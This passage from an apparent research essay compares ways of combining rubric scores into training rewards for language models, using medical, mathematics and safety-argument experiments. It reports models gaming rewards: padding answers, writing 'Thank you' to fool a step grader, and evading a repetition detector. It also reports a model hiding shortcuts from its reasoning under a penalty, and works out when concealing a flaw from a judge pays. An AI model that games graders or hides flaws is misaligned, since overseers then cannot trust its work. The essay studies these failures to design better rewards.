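A model can respond to a penalty by removing the flaw or by making it harder to find. Let D be the amount that the score drops if the judge learns of a flaw, and let q be the chance that the judge finds a flaw that the plan doesn't mention. Admitting the flaw costs D. Hiding it costs D only when the judge finds it, or qD on average. Hiding therefore gains

D − qD = (1 − q)D

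Suppose a plan would score 1 without its flaw, and the flaw affects one of ten equally weighted criteria. Then D, the score lost if the judge finds the flaw, is 0.1 under the mean and 1 under a veto. If the judge finds 80% of hidden flaws, hiding this one raises the plan's expected score by 0.02 under the mean and 0.2 under the veto. If the judge finds only 16%, the rate at which Teo and colleagues' system identified the stated errors in withdrawn papers, the gains are 0.084 and 0.84.

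The veto makes an honest repair more valuable too. Repairing a flaw recovers the whole of D, which is always more than hiding it recovers on average. But a sound experiment may be much harder to design than a vague paragraph is to write, and training can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the attempts. If the attempts include many successful concealments and few real repairs, the model will learn to conceal. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have a similar effect, leaving the errors that reviewers miss.

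A Google training run shows that a penalty can change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts there fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

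Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared. Features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. If actual shortcuts increased by the same proportion, those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it acknowledged fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less.

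Google's experiment supports only the premise that training can teach a model to stop mentioning a fault without giving it up. That premise holds for any penalty, including a deduction of a few points under an averaging rule. The prediction that a veto leads to more concealment than an average comes from the formula (1 − q)D, and the experiment didn't test it. Google compared runs in which the grader could see the reasoning with runs in which it could not, and did not vary the combining rule or the size of the penalty. The experiment was also small and was not part of any production model.

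One response is to penalize admitted flaws less than discovered ones. If the judge finds a hidden flaw with probability q and then deducts D, admitting the flaw gives a higher expected score when the penalty for admission, A, is less than qD. For a veto with D = 1, A must be less than 0.8 if the judge finds 80% of hidden flaws, but less than 0.16 if the judge finds only 16%. A must still be above zero, or the model could earn full reward by writing flawed plans and admitting the flaws. A reviewer can still refuse to fund a study that admits it has no valid measurement, even if the training reward scores that plan higher than one that conceals the same defect.

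Raising q, the chance that a hidden flaw is detected, helps under every rule because the gain from hiding the flaw shrinks to zero as detection becomes certain. A veto is therefore safest in training when it depends on something that rewording can't change, such as whether the code reproduces the reported numbers. It is most likely to teach concealment when the judge's main evidence of a flaw is the author's own description of it.

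## Training experiments that changed the scoring rule

If a weighted sum gives as much credit for an easy criterion as for a hard one, training should push a model towards the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training models to answer medical questions under several scoring rules, in some cases with identically worded criteria. The results are strong evidence against adding up separate marks on a long checklist, but only weak evidence for strict all-or-nothing scoring.

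### Medical answers under a weighted sum

The experiment trained two small versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each medical question came with a checklist, typically of 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and an AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. The reward for an answer was the weighted share of criteria it met. Each run lasted 300 training steps, and the researchers repeated it three times from different random starting points.

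Another AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then marked the models' answers to questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. It produced two scores out of 100, rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage uses the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the checklists used in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These test whether the answer gets the important decision right for the user, such as whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

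Training the smaller model on the weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the model had improved. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

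Two AI judges that saw pairs of answers but no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. The trained model's answers averaged about 11,700 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

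### The same criteria under other rules

In the most informative control, the researchers kept every criterion word for word but sorted each checklist into two to five groups. The judge passed a group only if all its criteria held, and the reward was the weighted share of groups passed. This rule raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. In another control, the judge read the whole original checklist and gave one overall mark, which raised appropriateness to 36.7.

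The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause. The clause names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. ProRubric reached 36.8.

| Reward used to train the smaller model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
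| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. This fits the earlier example of ten units of effort, in which raising the weight on the hard criterion changed nothing until that weight reached two thirds of the total.

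The control for length is less conclusive. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but at 6,800 characters they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if answers stayed at that length. But ProRubric's answers scored higher than the shortened ones despite averaging 9,800 characters, so length alone can't explain the difference between the rules.

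Besides changing the arithmetic, the grouped control had the judge look at related criteria together and give one verdict per group, which may have changed how it read the answers. None of the successful alternatives marks every criterion separately and adds up the results.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see which changes each rule would reward. The table gives the resulting change in reward on a 100-point scale.

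| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for merely naming things, and ProRubric penalized the needless test. But deleting the key advice lowered scores very little under any of the rules, although it is the closest of these edits to a decisive flaw. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant criterion or group, so they had no credit to lose.

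### What the other rules did not fix

Every model trained by reinforcement learning scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, whichever rule supplied the reward. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a model can still gain by adding material. The ProRubric paper describes the result as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out much of what the detailed criteria require. Judges without a rubric disagreed on whether the trade-off was worthwhile. In the pairs they could decide, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric-trained one 33% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 80% of the time.

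Limiting how far training could change the model made more difference than changing the scoring rule. The KL penalty, a common safeguard, lowers the reward as the model's outputs drift from the original model's. With the strongest penalty tested, appropriateness stayed at 49.3 under the weighted sum and 53.6 under ProRubric, and coverage was 28.4 under both. But the researchers argue that the models had nearly stopped learning at that setting. With a weaker penalty, the rules differed much more. ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A developer can therefore gain from combining a better rule with a limit on training.

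Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, did better than any of the rewards. The researchers used a published set of answers, each chosen from six candidates because it had the highest rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. The same kind of rubric was therefore useful for choosing examples, even though it did harm when its scores were added up as a reward. Fine-tuning also lowered some other scores, including a medical exam score by 5.7 points for the smaller model and a science test score by 12.0 points for the larger one.

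Strictness itself made little difference. When the judge could give each ProRubric group one of four marks instead of a pass or fail, appropriateness was 36.3, a change well within the variation between runs. Merging all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group gave an appropriateness score of 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. Under that rule, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the training groups, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from those groups.

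The results also varied by subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked answers in four subjects on four general criteria: dealing with the main request first, suiting the user, avoiding padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the average change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
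| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum improved the answers, and the researchers don't know why. On science tasks, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria mattered as well as grouping them. Science checklists averaged 7.5 criteria, against 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the effect of the subject can't be separated from the effect of the checklist. The weighted sum also did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a research topic.

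These scores come from an AI judge, but its agreement with physicians (0.62, where 1 is perfect) was almost as high as physicians' agreement with one another (0.65). Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores throughout: 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the weighted sum, 22.4 for the regrouped criteria and 20.3 for ProRubric. Both judges scored the regrouped criteria and ProRubric above the weighted sum, but they ranked those two in opposite orders.

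### Valuing a chain of steps by its worst one

The closest test of a weakest-link rule in training comes from mathematics. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model, an AI model that marks every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The standard training method credits each step with the sum of its own mark and all later ones, often giving less weight to distant steps. *Stop Summation* uses the lowest of those marks instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst mark, and later steps receive zero.

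Suppose that a solution has four steps with marks of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6.

| Step | Mark | Value under the sum | Value under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (faulty) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When step scores are added up, even the faulty step has a positive value because a high-scoring step follows it. A model can also raise the total by adding steps that score well without advancing the solution. Under the worst-step rule, extra steps can't make up for the mistake.

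In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation. They replace each mark rᵢ with

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

and then add up the results as usual. The fraction gives more weight to lower marks, and as T approaches zero, the worst step takes all of it. The experiments used T = 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average score on five tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. The model had learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored highly, without solving the problem. When it was trained on the worst step's score instead, the average rose to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached when rewarded only for correct final answers. Scoring each step also let the model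 match the accuracy of final-answer training in about 30% of the training steps.

Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that improvement came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose by 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues took these figures from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect what went wrong later in the run.

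At training step 270, the model that learned only from step marks began to hack the reward, and its step marks rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. It had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the process reward model gave these replies high marks because it failed to detect that no solution would follow. A weakest-link rule doesn't help here, because a nearly empty answer has no faulty step. Adding known answers for some of the problems prevented the failure, since an empty answer is never correct.

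Two other failures had different causes. In one, the model put its whole solution into one very long step, because the method for comparing attempts penalised those with more steps. The other occurred when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step marks while also checking some final answers. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. Marking solutions as wrong when a detector found repetition hardly helped, because the model began to produce kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

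The collapse under the sum is weaker evidence about rubrics than it seems. Adding steps to a solution can raise the sum, but a rubric's weighted mean has a fixed number of criteria, so padding a plan raises its mean only if the padding satisfies more criteria or impresses the judge.

The worst-step rule also worked for choosing among finished solutions, where the model could not adapt to it. Using the same approximation to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem gave 62.6% accuracy on a set of competition problems, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

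### Vetoes, prerequisites and clipped marks

Three other designs changed how the marks count without using a pure minimum. They used different models and tests, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

| Design | Comparison | Average score with the design | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential criteria as vetoes, with other changes (Yu and colleagues) | Checking final answers | 77.7, 78.1, 78.2 | 76.4, 76.4, 77.4 |
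| Soft links between criteria (*Mitigating False Credit Propagation*) | Weighted sum | 72.6, 73.9 | 66.4, 66.6 |
| Strict gates on the same links (*Mitigating False Credit Propagation*) | Weighted sum | 64.0, 64.1 | 66.4, 66.6 |
| Clipped marks (Fan and colleagues) | Average of raw marks | 52.2 | 45.8 |

Yu and colleagues' gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points came from a package that included the veto, fixed programs that checked some criteria, and a judge that could not see the images. The veto was also relative, because they rescaled each criterion's marks to run from 0 to 1 within a group of answers before applying it. Raw marks of 0.4, 0.6 and 1, for example, become 0, 0.33 and 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the middle answer fails an essential criterion that it had originally passed. This rescaling can be useful in training, which only compares attempts with one another. It would be a mistake in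 approving a safety argument, because the verdict shouldn't depend on which other arguments are being assessed.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tested soft and strict versions of its links between criteria. The soft version reduces a criterion's mark when a prerequisite looks doubtful. If a strong prerequisite has probability q of holding, the mark is multiplied by q + 0.2(1 − q). For example, if a plan earns 0.9 for interpreting its results but has only a 10% chance of having a valid measurement, that mark falls to 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25. The strict version removes all credit when the judge marks the prerequisite as failed.

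Soft links beat the weighted sum by 6.2 and 7.3 points for the two models. Strict gates did worse than the sum, probably because of errors in the judge's marks. Where human annotators confirmed that a prerequisite held, strict gates kept only 23% of the credit that depended on it, while soft links kept 65%. Random links did slightly worse than no links on the medical test, so the links have to match the real dependencies at least roughly.

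About half of the benefit came from clearer criteria. Writing each prerequisite into the criterion that depended on it, while keeping the weighted sum, raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the soft links. A developer who doesn't want to change the formula can therefore still gain by rewriting "interprets the results cautiously" as "interprets the results cautiously and has a valid way of measuring them".

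Fan and colleagues limited the effect of extreme marks, which is almost the opposite of adding a veto. They sorted all the marks for a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, used the median of each cluster as a floor and a ceiling, and then averaged the clipped marks as usual. A model trained this way on writing tasks scored 52.2, compared with 45.8 for one trained on raw marks and 43.3 for the untrained model.

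The floor stops one extremely low mark from pulling down an answer's score, which helps if the mark is an error and hurts if it reflects a decisive flaw. The study can't separate these cases because its standard for ranking answers is the number of criteria they satisfy, so a fatal failure counts the same as a minor one. In a mixed rule, a developer could clip the marks that go into the average and leave the vetoes unclipped.

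### Missing criteria and lenient judges

A rival explanation for the medical results is that rubrics leave out important failures. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. Even when a strong judge supplied the reward, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained one. The gains were mostly in completeness and on criteria for whether something is present, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. The rubrics had no negative weights, so they did not directly penalize adding something wrong or irrelevant.

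Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the combining rule, so their results can't show how much of the harm it caused. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides evidence that the rule and a missing criterion did similar amounts of harm. Regrouping the same criteria raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the weighted sum but adding a criterion for answering the question, staying within its scope and suiting the user raised it to 34.2. Making both changes, by adding the criterion to ProRubric, raised it to 43.1.

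The added criterion is a slightly unfair test, because it nearly duplicates what the appropriateness score measures. The training judge also applied it mainly to length. On this criterion, the judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms to them, and only 57.1% after they deleted each answer's key sentence. Writing down a missing criterion doesn't ensure that the judge will apply it to the intended flaw.

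Lenient judges also cause damage by giving credit that stronger judges reject. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models on criteria for which the model being trained had just begun to earn credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

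In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. The same error could occur under any rule that asks a judge to pass a group of criteria only if all of them hold, because grouping turns them into one compound criterion, which a lenient judge may pass with a part missing. The developer could ask for a separate verdict on each part and combine the verdicts with a formula, but false failures would then accumulate, as they probably did under the strict gates.

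The usual argument for averaging is that independent errors partly cancel, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) applies it to training rewards. A bias that affects every criterion doesn't cancel, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can increase that bias instead of improving the work. If a judge marks long or confident answers too generously on every criterion, the lowest mark will be too high as well.

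*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had already tested a weakest-link rule across judges. It combined the scores of five reward models by taking the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, or the lowest score. The paper found the lowest score inferior to the alternatives. The lowest score was also meaningful only after a correction, because reward models trained on pairs of answers can have different zero points.

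Using several models reduced reward hacking under the better rules but didn't eliminate it because the models shared some errors. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding models with a shared bias only brings training closer to the biased reward.

### From medical answers and mathematics to plans and safety arguments

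The warning about weighted sums probably applies to research plans too. Like a medical answer, a plan can depend on one decision and still earn marks for dozens of easy additions. Training on research plans has already made them less feasible and added superfluous detail. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because most of these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the writing results show that training with a weighted sum can also help.

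A safety argument is closer to a mathematical solution, since one wrong step can make either fail. But the best results in mathematics depended on having correct answers to some of the problems. For research plans, a developer could use completed studies with known outcomes. For safety arguments, the nearest substitute is a set of arguments with planted flaws, which can show whether the score responds to those flaws but not whether a new system is safe.

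None of these experiments measured how often a trained model's work contains a rare decisive flaw. Even appropriateness is an average over many questions, so a model could score better on it while making a few more decisive mistakes. The experiments also didn't test whether a stricter rule leads a model to hide its flaws. A company that trains a model on vetoes would need to check both.

The developer can begin with the kind of edit that the medical researchers made before training. It takes plans that experts consider good, removes the comparison group or the only valid measurement, and sees how far the score falls. For a safety argument, it would remove the evidence for a necessary claim. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which keeps the weighted sum, describes a useful check for later, in which a stronger judge from another model family marks the same answers as the training judge every 20 training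 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's don't, the developer should stop training and find out what the model has learned.
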